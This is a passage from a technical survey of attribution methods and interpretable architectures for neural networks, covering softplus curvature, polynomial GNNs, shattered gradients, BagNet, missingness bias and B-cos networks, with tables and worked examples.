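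Softplus also causes problems when β is small. Its output at zero is ln 2/β, which grows without limit as β shrinks. Applying softplus n times in a row to zero gives ln(n + 1)/β, so ten applications at β = 0.1 give about 24. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) therefore proposes centered softplus, which adds a correction so that an input of zero gives an output of zero.

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) instead trains networks to widen the gaps between the scores of different features, without trying to change the curvature. This protects the ranking of the features, but not their scores. If two features score 5 and 1, a small change in the gradient can't reverse their order, whereas features that score 2.1 and 2 could easily swap.

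### Smooth or homogeneous, but not both

Softplus breaks the homogeneity that makes Input×Gradient equal to Integrated Gradients in networks without biases. So does every other smooth, nonlinear activation that acts on one number at a time. Homogeneity requires H(αz) = αH(z) for every α ≥ 0. Setting z = 1 and z = −1 shows that H must be a straight line on each side of zero. Different slopes would create a kink at zero, so a smooth H must have the same slope on both sides. This makes H linear, along with any network built from it.

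The table compares activations in a network with one feature and one unit, f(x) = H(x), at x = 2.

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Input×Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | None (kink) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.25 | 1.76 | 1.43 |
| GELU | 0.8 | 2.17 | 1.95 |

With ReLU, a single backward pass gives complete attributions, but the gradients can jump. With softplus or GELU, the gradients change gradually, but a complete attribution requires many gradient evaluations. SwiGLU is also smooth and not homogeneous, but its curvature is unbounded because one of its factors multiplies the curvature of the other.

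### Polynomial networks

Polynomials are a third option. They are smooth and generally not homogeneous, but a computer can integrate them exactly from their values at a fixed number of points. *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in APEX, a system for graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules by passing information between connected nodes.

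The PolyGIN network replaces ReLU with z + θz², where θ is learned, and replaces normalization with a learned scaling factor that doesn't depend on the input. Each block can at most double the polynomial degree, so a network with L blocks is a polynomial of degree at most 2^L. Along the straight path from baseline to input, each derivative is a polynomial of degree at most 2^L − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard way of choosing points and weights for an integral, is exact for polynomials up to degree 2m − 1 with m points. The method therefore needs 2^(L−1) gradient evaluations to compute the integral exactly.

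For example, two blocks could produce f(x) = x⁴. At x = 1 with a zero baseline, the derivative along the path is 4α³, and its integral is 1. Averaging the derivative at α = 0.25 and α = 0.75 gives 0.875. Averaging it at the Gauss–Legendre points, α ≈ 0.211 and 0.789, gives exactly 1.

Feng and colleagues compared PolyGIN with GIN, the standard network it is based on, on five datasets with ten training runs each. PolyGIN was 0.7 points more accurate on one dataset and between 0.05 and 0.9 points less accurate on the others. It had almost the same number of parameters but needed more training passes on three datasets, with 800 instead of 100 on one and about twice as many on the other two. With four blocks, eight gradient evaluations were enough to make the scores add up to the change in output, apart from rounding error. Unlike the one-pass formula for homogeneous networks, this method works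 with any baseline.

APEX also beat five other explanation methods in tests that scrambled the features of some nodes and measured the fall in the predicted probability. When all the methods were applied to the same PolyGIN networks, ordinary Integrated Gradients with 50 points did almost exactly as well as APEX, so exact integration doesn't explain APEX's lead. The other methods improved little on PolyGIN, and several got worse. The polynomial design therefore reduces the computation needed for one kind of attribution, but doesn't make the network easier to explain in general.

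The number of gradient evaluations grows quickly with depth. Ten blocks would need 512 and twenty would need 524,288, far more than Integrated Gradients normally uses. Repeated squaring can also make activations very large, and the learned scaling may not keep a deep network stable. Softmax attention, LayerNorm and RMSNorm are not polynomials, so the guarantee doesn't cover standard transformers. Some experimental language models use a related polynomial component, the bilinear layer.

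### Shattered gradients

Depth affects how quickly gradients change from one input to another. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, built ReLU networks that took a single number as input and had 200 units per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer and random starting weights, the gradient changed gradually from each input to the next. With 24 layers it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at its neighbour.

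The correlation between the gradients for two inputs falls with depth because each gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are on for any given input, and that a quarter are on for both inputs in a pair. A path through L layers then contributes for one input with probability 1/2^L and for both with probability 1/4^L. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a correlation of 1/2^L between the two gradients.

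Skip connections slow this loss because they carry the signal past the ReLUs whether or not the units are on, and the correlation becomes (3/4)^L. Adding batch normalization slows the loss much further by shrinking the contribution of later layers relative to the signal in the skip connections, and the correlation becomes about 1/√L.

| Layers | No skip connections | Skip connections | Skip connections and batch normalization |
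|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |

Scaling down the branches that run alongside the skip connections helps even more. In a 100-layer network with batch normalization, multiplying each branch by 0.1 raises the predicted correlation from 0.1 to 0.7.

In networks without skip connections, however, batch normalization makes units switch on and off more often as the input changes, which makes gradients at different inputs less correlated. This might help explain why removing batch normalization raised IDSDS in VGG-16. In ResNet-50, Fixup's small starting weights may preserve the correlation, as scaled-down branches do.

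Both explanations are speculative because the theory describes networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns, and they didn't test attributions. If some shattering remains, it should harm methods that rely on the gradient at a single point the most. Deleting a patch moves the input far, so a gradient that changes completely over a short distance can't predict the result.

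### Depth, width and backbone under IDSDS

The IDSDS results do show worse attributions in deeper networks. Hesse and colleagues found that scores fell with depth across ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers, and also across VGG networks. Almost all methods also scored lower on a wide ResNet-50 than on the standard version, which has fewer channels in its layers. Among the three backbones they compared, VGG-16 had the highest scores, followed by ResNet-50 and then ViT-B/16. They again published plots rather than numbers.

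Hesse and colleagues suggest that networks with more parameters are more complex and therefore harder to explain. The number of parameters can't be the whole reason, because VGG-16 has about 138 million and ResNet-50 has about 26 million. Accuracy fits the pattern better, since the networks with lower IDSDS were more accurate in all of these comparisons. They were also more robust to missing patches. The table gives their accuracy after fine-tuning on images with blank patches, and how many points they lost when the most harmful patch in each image was blank.

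| Network | Accuracy on intact images | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.55% | 27.1 |
| VGG-16 | 72.07% | 25.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.92% | 23.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.90% | 22.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.47% | 20.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.78% | 21.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.74% | 18.2 |

A network that copes well with a missing patch can probably find the same evidence elsewhere in the image, as in the earlier example with two dogs. Larger networks may therefore score lower partly because single deletion describes them less well, even if their attributions are no less faithful in other respects. But coping with missing patches doesn't always lower the score, as BagNet-33 loses only 13.2 points and has by far the highest IDSDS.

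Shattered gradients are probably not the main cause of the decline either. They should hurt methods that follow the gradient back to the pixels more than Grad-CAM, which usually follows it through only the last few layers. But Grad-CAM and a close variant tended to do best on the networks with the highest IDSDS, while Integrated Gradients with a random-noise baseline did best on those with the lowest. However, Integrated Gradients averages over many points, which may protect it from some of the noise.

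The backbone comparison leaves the most variables uncontrolled. VGG-16 uses ReLU and has no skip connections. ResNet-50 adds skip connections and batch normalization. ViT-B/16 replaces convolutions with attention, batch normalization with LayerNorm, and ReLU with GELU. The low score of ViT-B/16 therefore can't show whether GELU helps or harms attributions, and Hesse and colleagues did not test activation functions separately. The order of the backbones also depends on the test. In FunnyBirds, the best overall score on the vision transformer equalled the best on VGG-16 and was higher than the score of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50.

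The depth comparison is cleaner, but ResNet-18 also uses simpler blocks than the deeper ResNets, so only the steps from 50 to 101 and 152 layers change depth alone. The earlier check with different random seeds repeated only the fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between separately trained networks.

The wide ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are the most useful pair for a developer to compare because their accuracy is almost the same. Hesse and colleagues found that adding depth lowered IDSDS more, relative to the accuracy gained, than adding width did. So a developer who needs a more accurate ResNet-50 would probably do better to widen it than to deepen it, although this advice rests on a single pair of trained networks.

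## Small receptive fields and tolerance of missing patches

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input that can affect its value. In convolutional networks it widens with depth, because a 3×3 convolution computes each value from a 3×3 block of the layer below. *This actually looks like that* (2024) reports that the receptive field in the last layers of a ResNet-50 covers 427×427 pixels, larger than the 224×224 images these networks usually process. One value in the final feature maps can therefore depend on the whole image.

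*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet to prevent this. BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3×3 convolutions replaced by 1×1 convolutions, which take input from a single position. In BagNet-33, each value in the last layer depends on a 33×33-pixel window, about 2% of the picture.

### How BagNet adds up its evidence

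BagNet classifies an image in four steps:

1. It turns each window into a list of 2,048 numbers. The windows overlap.
2. A linear classifier turns each list into one score per class, without access to any other window.
3. For each class, the network averages the scores of all windows. This average is the logit.
4. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

With n windows x_p and a score s_c(x_p) for class c, the logit is

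f_c(x) = (1/n) · Σ_p s_c(x_p)

Suppose an image has only four patches, which don't overlap, and the network has to choose between "bicycle" and "unicycle".

| Patch | Bicycle score | Unicycle score | Share of bicycle logit | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | 9 | 8 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Rear wheel | 9 | 8 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Frame | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sky | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
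| Whole image | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Each share is a patch's score divided by four, so computing it requires no gradients, and the shares add up exactly to the logit. The difference between two classes' logits can be split among the patches in the same way. The wheels contribute most to the "bicycle" logit, but the frame contributes most to the difference between "bicycle" and "unicycle".

These shares add up to the logit, not to its difference from a baseline. If a blank patch scores −1 for "bicycle", blanking the frame lowers the logit by 1.25 instead of 1. To satisfy completeness with a blank baseline, a developer has to subtract the blank patch's score from every patch's score.

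BagNet's explanation is exact because its small receptive field ties each score to a known piece of the image; averaging alone would not be enough. An ordinary ResNet-50 also ends with an average and a linear classifier, so its logit is also a sum of scores, one for each position in the final grid. But each position can draw on the whole image, so its score can't be attributed to the pixels beneath it alone. Brendel and Bethge make this objection to earlier heatmaps built from such scores.

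### Accuracy and speed

With windows of 17×17 pixels, BagNet reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as AlexNet. With windows of 33×33 pixels, it reached 87.6%. In the earlier bias experiment, the ResNet-50 with biases reached 92.56%.

The gap is larger in top-1 accuracy. In the IDSDS study by Hesse and colleagues, BagNet-33's accuracy rose from 64.21% to 68.37% after fine-tuning on images with blank patches, while ResNet-50's rose from 76.12% to 76.92%. Some of BagNet's gain may be due to numerical precision, because its published weights are unusually sensitive to rounding. They score about 66.7% at full 32-bit precision but 64.2% in a faster, less precise format.

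BagNet is also slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570, because it shrinks its feature maps less. However, the forward pass that classifies an image also produces the explanation.

### What BagNet cannot see, and what stays hidden

BagNet ignores how distant parts relate to one another. In the example, an image of four separate wheels would get a bicycle logit of 9, compared with 5 for a real bicycle.

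Brendel and Bethge tested how far other networks share this property. They replaced separate squares, covering about a quarter of the image in total, with each square's average colour, first one at a time and then all at once. In an additive network, the individual drops in the logit add up to the joint drop. VGG-16 showed little interaction between squares more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. Networks with more interaction also tended to have a lower IDSDS, which supports the earlier suggestion that single deletion describes larger networks less well.

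The exact decomposition gives each window's contribution to the score but doesn't explain how the pixels inside the window produce it. A 33×33 colour window contains 3,267 numbers, which pass through dozens of nonlinear layers before they become a score. BagNet-33 misclassified a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, and its heatmap highlighted pieces of green cucumber. Brendel and Bethge had to look at the patches to guess that the apple-like edges were responsible. They also found that BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it up. The heatmap locates the fingers but can't show whether colour, shape or texture matters. Gradient-based attribution within a window could help, but it would have all the problems described in the earlier sections, on a smaller scale.

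Brendel and Bethge also used BagNet's heatmaps to choose which parts of an image to hide from other networks. After they masked the 100 highest-scoring squares of 8×8 pixels, ResNet-50's probability for its leading class averaged 0.29 with BagNet-33's heatmap and 0.49 with Integrated Gradients computed on ResNet-50. BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 probably rely on many of the same patches, but ResNet-50's unfamiliarity with masked images may have contributed to the result.

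### Letting patches interact again

Several later designs keep BagNet's local features but add a way to relate them to each other. In *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025) put an attention layer between BagNet-33 and the final scores. They used the model to grade two eye diseases from photographs of the retina. They also trained a sparse version with a penalty on the absolute size of the scores, which pushes most of them towards zero.

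| Network | Accuracy, macular degeneration | Accuracy, diabetic retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.2% | 85.7% |
| BagNet-33 | 74.5% | 85.9% |
| BagNet-33 with attention | 76.8% | 86.0% |
| BagNet-33 with attention, sparse | 77.3% | 85.3% |

The small receptive field did not reduce performance on diabetic retinopathy, but it reduced performance by 3.7 points on macular degeneration, where the lesions can be larger. Attention recovered most of that loss. The effect of relying on local features therefore depends heavily on the task, and ImageNet results may not predict it well.

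The sparse hybrid's heatmaps also marked diabetic lesions more precisely than plain BagNet's. However, attention mixes information between positions before the network scores them, so each score can depend on patches elsewhere in its attention window. The scores still average to the logit, but the hybrid loses BagNet's exact link between a score and a piece of the image. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) combines a BagNet-33 branch with a second branch that covers the whole image, so the local scores alone can't account for the combined decision. By contrast, *This actually looks like that* keeps the link between scores and pieces of the image. Its network compares patches with learned examples, called prototypes, and uses BagNet so that each match refers to a small region of fixed size.

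*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) applied the additive idea to transformers. A standard vision transformer gathers evidence in an extra class token, and all tokens exchange information in every layer. In the Hindered Transformer (HiT), only the class token reads from other tokens, and it only adds up what it reads. Its final value is therefore a sum of contributions, one per patch and layer, and so is the logit.

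HiT's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 75.0%, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B, a standard transformer of similar design. HiT averages neighbouring tokens partway through the network, which enlarges the patches. Without that step, its accuracy was 71.5%. In a smaller version, replacing the averaging with convolutions that mix neighbouring patches raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9% after the same number of training epochs, so isolating the patches seems to account for much of the lost accuracy.

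HiT's contributions add up exactly to the output, but they aren't independent, because the attention weights depend on all the patches. Take two patches with values 6 and 2 and equal weights of ½. The output is 4, and the contributions are 3 and 1. If the second patch disappears, the first gets the full weight and the output rises to 6, even though the second patch had a positive contribution. In BagNet, replacing one patch can change another patch's score only if their windows overlap.

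Jeanneret and colleagues compared HiT's own heatmaps with Grad-CAM on the same network by restoring patches to a blank image, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The average probability of the predicted class was 0.57 with HiT's heatmaps and 0.49 with Grad-CAM, so the built-in attribution was somewhat better.

### What a blank patch does to a network

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied how networks respond when part of an image is missing. All perturbation methods depend on this response. When they blacked out random 16×16 patches in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image missing, most of its changed predictions had little to do with the original class. Jain and colleagues call this distortion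 missingness bias.

Convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels, so any missing patches have to be filled in. A vision transformer processes a set of tokens, each of which encodes its position. Jain and colleagues removed the tokens for the missing patches before the first attention layer and left the rest unchanged. Their transformer, ViT-S, which is slightly smaller than ResNet-50, mostly kept its original predictions or switched to related classes. It was also more robust than ResNet-50 when they blacked out the patches instead, so dropping tokens explains only part of its advantage.

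To see how this affects attributions, they used LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME removes random sets of patches, here 1,000 times per image, and fits a linear model that predicts the logit based on which patches are present. The linear model's weights are the attribution scores.

Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours. The highest-scoring patches overlapped between colours barely more than randomly chosen patches would. They then removed the highest-scoring patches and counted how often the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, it changed no more often with LIME's scores than with random scores or scores from a different network. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, it changed clearly more often with the network's own LIME scores than with either alternative.

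LIME may have correctly described how ResNet-50 responds to black squares, but that response obscures how the network uses the photograph, which is what a developer wants to know.

### Masking without retraining

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, made convolutional networks ignore missing regions without changing the networks' weights. Their method, layer masking, carries a map of the missing region through the network. Before each convolution, it fills a narrow strip inside the region's edge with averages of the neighbouring values, so that the edge doesn't look like an object. The final average includes only positions that received some visible input.

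They removed 16×16 patches in random order and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over all amounts removed. The average was 18% with black patches, 24% with grey ones and 58% with layer masking. LIME improved too, as the table shows for 512 images. The accuracy column gives the network's accuracy after the 20 highest-scoring patches were turned grey, so lower is better. The last column shows how well the scores match the outline of the object.

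| How LIME removes patches | Accuracy without top 20 patches | Match with object |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 70.1% | 0.02 |
| Grey | 60.9% | 0.08 |
| Layer masking | 33.4% | 0.25 |

The accuracy column is better evidence of faithfulness, because the network might not rely on the object. The test used the same network and the same grey patches for all three rows, which should, if anything, favour LIME with grey. Layer masking still found patches that mattered far more.

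### Training with missing patches

The other remedy is to train the network on incomplete images. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out, LIME's scores for it became clearly better than random. The same training made little difference for ViT-S, and they concluded that vision transformers don't need it. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* likewise treats dropping tokens as free of missingness bias.

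Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, disagreed with Jain and colleagues. They compared a transformer's class probabilities for complete and incomplete images. With most ways of removing patches, the probabilities stayed close while less than a quarter of the image was missing. Beyond that, they diverged unless the network had trained with random masking. After such training, blanking patches worked about as well as hiding them from the attention layers. The disagreement may arise because Jain and colleagues mainly checked whether the top prediction changed, which is a coarser measure. Covert and colleagues' result matters for attribution because methods such as LIME fit the size of the logit and often remove about half the patches.

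Results from Hesse and colleagues also suggest that transformers benefit from fine-tuning, at least when patches are blank. With the most harmful of 16 patches blanked, ViT-B/16 classified 57.9% of images correctly before fine-tuning and 64.6% afterwards.

Covert and colleagues fine-tuned their network to reproduce the original network's prediction for the whole image when given only a random subset of its patches. The best possible output is the original network's average prediction over everything the hidden patches might contain. This defines "missing" precisely, without relying on a fill colour.

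Covert and colleagues then used the fine-tuned network to estimate Shapley values. A patch's Shapley value is the change in output from adding it to a set of other patches, averaged over all possible sets. In the earlier example with two dogs, both dogs get equal credit. With 196 patches there are too many sets to try them all, so they trained a second transformer to predict the values in one pass. Its estimates were about as accurate as those from a standard sampling method that evaluated the network 120,000 times.

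The table gives the average probability of the correct class as patches are removed, starting with the highest-scoring, so lower values are better. The tests used photographs from ten ImageNet classes and X-rays of bones and joints.

| Attribution | Photographs | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.847 |
| Removing one patch at a time | 0.917 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.573 |
| LRP adapted to transformers | 0.779 | 0.551 |
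| Estimated Shapley values | 0.691 | 0.307 |

All rows use the fine-tuned network, so unfamiliar images can't explain the differences. Removing one patch at a time barely beat a random order on the photographs, probably because the remaining patches made up for each missing one. Explaining a network that tolerates missing patches may therefore require removing many patches together. Deletion tests suit methods based on removal, although RISE is also based on removal and did worse than LRP. The Shapley estimates come from a second neural network, which can also make mistakes.

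### Cheaper corrections and built-in masks

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) argue that retraining is often unnecessary. Their method, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear correction to its logits z, replacing them with Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for an incomplete input matches the network's original prediction for the complete one. This fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one.

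One of their examples is a transformer that detected a brain tumour in a scan but classified the scan as healthy when irrelevant regions were blacked out, even though the tumour was still visible. They measured bias by how far the frequencies of the predicted classes shifted when inputs lost features. Across medical images, questions and tables of patient data, MCal often reduced this shift more than retraining or built-in handling of missing inputs did. It also improved LIME's choice of important patches on the brain scans.

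Class frequencies are a weak test, however, because they can match even when many individual predictions are wrong. This is less of a worry for MCal, which kept or improved accuracy on incomplete inputs, but a linear correction can't restore evidence that the network failed to extract. The number of parameters in the correction also grows quickly with the number of classes. These medical tasks have few classes, but ImageNet's 1,000 would require about a million parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting in such cases.

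A network can also mask its own input. The classifier in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) covers parts of the image with noise and predicts from what remains, so the mask is faithful to that prediction by construction. It may not explain the prediction for the complete image. In tests that removed or restored pixels in order of importance, the masks did better than Occlusion only after about 20% of the pixels had changed, so they were less reliable for identifying the few most important pixels.

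## B-cos networks: layers that reward alignment between weights and inputs

BagNet's attributions are exact because each score depends only on a small window of the image. B-cos networks keep large receptive fields but change what each unit computes. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) replaced the linear units of standard image networks with units that respond strongly only when their weights point in nearly the same direction as their input.

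An ordinary linear unit without a bias computes w·x, which equals ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos(x, w). The cosine is 1 if the weights and the input point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A B-cos unit first rescales the weights to length 1, which gives ŵ, and then multiplies the result by an extra power of the cosine:

B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ·x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

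The developer chooses the exponent B, usually 1.5 or 2. With B = 1 the unit is linear. With B = 2 and an input of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81, while a cosine of 0.1 gives 0.01. The unit is nonlinear by itself when B is above 1, so a network of such units can work without ReLU.

### How the exponent turns the weights towards the input

Training can increase the output of an ordinary unit by making its weights larger. The output of a B-cos unit cannot exceed ‖x‖, and it reaches that limit only when the weights and the input point in the same direction. Training can therefore increase the unit's output for a given input only by turning the weights towards that input.

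The exponent matters when a unit must also not respond to other inputs. Suppose a unit should respond to the pattern (0.8, 0.6) but not to the distractor (0, 1). The table shows the weights of length 1 that maximise the output for the pattern minus any positive output for the distractor.

| B | Best weights | Cosine with the pattern | Output for the pattern | Output for the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
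| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | (0.86, 0.51) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The best linear weights ignore the second feature because the distractor has it too, even though it is a large part of the pattern. A higher B suppresses the output for the poorly aligned distractor, so the weights can move closer to the pattern. Böhle and colleagues showed the same effect by training single units on two problems that shared one class but differed in the other. The weights for the shared class differed a lot between the problems when the units were linear, but were the same at high B.

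The argument extends to a whole network, whose output reaches its upper limit only if every unit is aligned with its input. Böhle and colleagues train with binary cross-entropy, which rewards large logits for the correct class and so pushes every layer towards alignment. This doesn't guarantee full alignment, since each unit processes many different images and can't align with all of them.

### Collapsing the layers into one matrix

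For a given input, the cosine factor is just a number, so a B-cos layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Each row of this matrix holds one unit's weights ŵ times that unit's factor. A stack of layers multiplies the input by several matrices in turn, and their product is a single matrix W(x):

f(x) = W_L(a_L) · … · W_2(a_2) · W_1(x) · x = W(x)x

Here a_l is the input to layer l. Suppose the first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second layer has one unit with weights (0.6, 0.8). With B = 2 and x = (0.6, 0.8), the cosines in the first layer are 0.6 and 0.8, so it outputs (0.36, 0.64). The cosine between this output and the second layer's weights is 0.99, and the final output is 0.72. Multiplying the matrices gives W(x) = (0.36, 0.63), so the two features contribute 0.21 and 0.51, which add up to the final output. B-cos layers have no biases because a bias in either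 layer would add a term that W(x) doesn't include.

A single backward pass computes one row of W(x) if it treats the cosine factors as constants. A pixel's score is the sum of its contributions over the colour channels.

Böhle and colleagues use six colour channels instead of three: red, green and blue (r, g and b), plus 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b. With only the first three, a black pixel is all zeros and can't contribute to a logit. Because r and 1 − r can't both be zero, the six-channel encoding gives every pixel some nonzero values, and the all-zero baseline no longer corresponds to any image. The extra channels also allow a row of W(x) to be drawn as a colour picture, and in trained networks these pictures resemble the object.

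### Two complete attributions for the same output

Completeness doesn't determine which attribution to use. For a single unit with w = (1, 0), x = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2, the input has length 1 and its cosine with w is 0.6, so the output is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

| Scores | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos explanation, W(x)x | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.59 | −0.23 | 0.36 |
| Drop in output after deletion | 0.36 | −0.24 | 0.12 |

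The B-cos explanation treats the cosine factor as a constant, so x₂, whose weight is zero, gets a score of zero. Input×Gradient also counts each feature's effect on the cosine. A larger x₂ turns the input away from the weights and lowers the output, so x₂ gets a negative score. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores as Input×Gradient, because scaling the whole input by a positive number doesn't change the cosine, which makes the unit nonnegatively homogeneous.

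Reproducing the output exactly doesn't decide between the B-cos and Input×Gradient scores either. The gradient at this point is (0.98, −0.29), and its dot product with x is also 0.36, as is that of infinitely many other pairs of numbers. Deletion supports the B-cos score for x₁ but the Input×Gradient score for x₂, since removing x₂ raises the output from 0.36 to 0.6.

The B-cos explanation shows which parts of the input matched the unit's weights, whereas Input×Gradient describes how the output would respond to small changes. A developer who wants to know what pattern the network found may therefore prefer the B-cos explanation. However, it assigns no attribution to a feature that affects the output only by weakening the match. Methods that hold attention weights or normalization divisors fixed have the same limitation.

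The choice also matters less when alignment is strong. At x = (0.96, 0.28), where the cosine is 0.96, the two attributions are (0.92, 0) and (0.99, −0.07). They are identical at perfect alignment, because the cosine is then at its maximum, where small changes to the input hardly affect it.

Experiments that compared attributions on the same network also support W(x)x. Böhle and colleagues found that it localised better on B-cos image networks than any post-hoc method they tried, including Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, tested a B-cos text classifier for hate speech using comprehensiveness, a measure that masks the highest-scoring 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the tokens and averages the fall in the predicted class's probability, in percentage points. W(x)x scored 59.66 and Input×Gradient 44.93. Masked text may be unfamiliar to the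 classifier, but the problem is the same for both attributions. These results are a better reason to prefer W(x)x than its exactness is.

### Accuracy, localisation and speed

Böhle and colleagues first trained a plain network of nine B-cos layers on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with no ReLU and no normalization. At B = 2 it reached 91.5% accuracy, about the same as a 20-layer ResNet. They then added MaxOut, in which each unit computes two B-cos outputs and passes on the larger. With MaxOut, accuracy was 93.5% at B = 1, peaked at 93.8% at B = 1.25, and fell to 93.2% at B = 2 and 92.4% at B = 2.5. Localisation improved substantially as B increased, so a developer can give up a little accuracy for better localisation.

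On ImageNet, they compared B-cos versions of four networks with the published standard versions.

| Network | Standard, top-1 accuracy | B-cos, top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% |

Training the B-cos DenseNet for 200 epochs instead of 100, with a better learning-rate schedule, raised its accuracy to 74.4% and closed the gap. The larger drawback was that rescaling the weights and computing the cosines increased training and inference time by up to 60%, although Böhle and colleagues expect an optimised implementation to reduce this overhead considerably.

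The grid pointing game tested localisation on grids of nine photographs, so an even spread of attribution would score 11%. The B-cos explanations came close to a perfect score, better than any post-hoc method applied to the standard networks.

The same matrix product explains units inside the network. Böhle and colleagues found units in a DenseNet that responded to wheels, faces or eyes in different colours and poses. Several others responded mainly to watermarks, which suggests the kind of shortcut that attributions are supposed to reveal.

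### Adding normalization and attention

The first B-cos networks had no normalization layers, which made them harder to train. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) added these layers without their learned biases. It treats the division by the standard deviation as another input-dependent factor, so it becomes part of W(x). LayerNorm can still subtract the mean, which is itself a linear function of the input, but batch normalization can't because its stored average would act as a hidden bias.

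Attention layers also fit the B-cos framework because, for a given input, the attention weights are fixed and the layer multiplies its tokens by a matrix. Böhle and colleagues got the best results when they kept the queries, keys and values linear and used B-cos units only for the projection that follows. Their strongest models exceeded 80% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

However, the explanation of a vision transformer is slightly incomplete, because the network adds a learned vector to each token to encode its position, and part of the output comes from these vectors instead of the image. Böhle and colleagues found no harm to the explanations in practice, but they left designing a network without these added vectors to future work.

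### Converting networks that already exist

Training from scratch is too expensive for many developers, so Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, convert trained networks instead. The first steps don't change the function:

1. Extend the first layer to six colour channels. The weight w for red becomes w/2 for r and −w/2 for 1 − r, and likewise for green and blue. After the usual normalization of the image, the second channel is the negative of the first, so the sum is unchanged.
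2. Keep the ReLUs. ReLU is a MaxOut between a unit's output and zero, so it fits the matrix formula.
3. Keep the original lengths of the weights.
4. Treat each linear layer as a B-cos layer with B = 1.

The developer then sets B to 2, removes the biases and fine-tunes the network, which now computes a different function. Making these changes gradually brought no clear advantage.

Keeping the original weight lengths removes the upper limit on each unit's output, which removes part of the argument for alignment. Arya and colleagues reply that a normalization layer after a B-cos layer cancels the length of the weights. Not every B-cos layer is followed by a normalization layer, but the converted networks localised about as well as B-cos networks trained from scratch. The table gives their localisation scores on grids of nine photographs.

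| Version | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 21.2% | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| Converted, B = 1 | 33.8% | 45.8% | 30.4% |
| Converted, B = 1.25 | 68.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Converted, B = 1.5 | 84.2% | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| Converted, B = 2 | 87.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| B-cos from scratch | 88.0% | 90.4% | 92.3% |

Most of the improvement came between B = 1 and B = 1.5. Each network's accuracy varied by less than one point in this range, so the fine-tuned networks show hardly any trade-off there.

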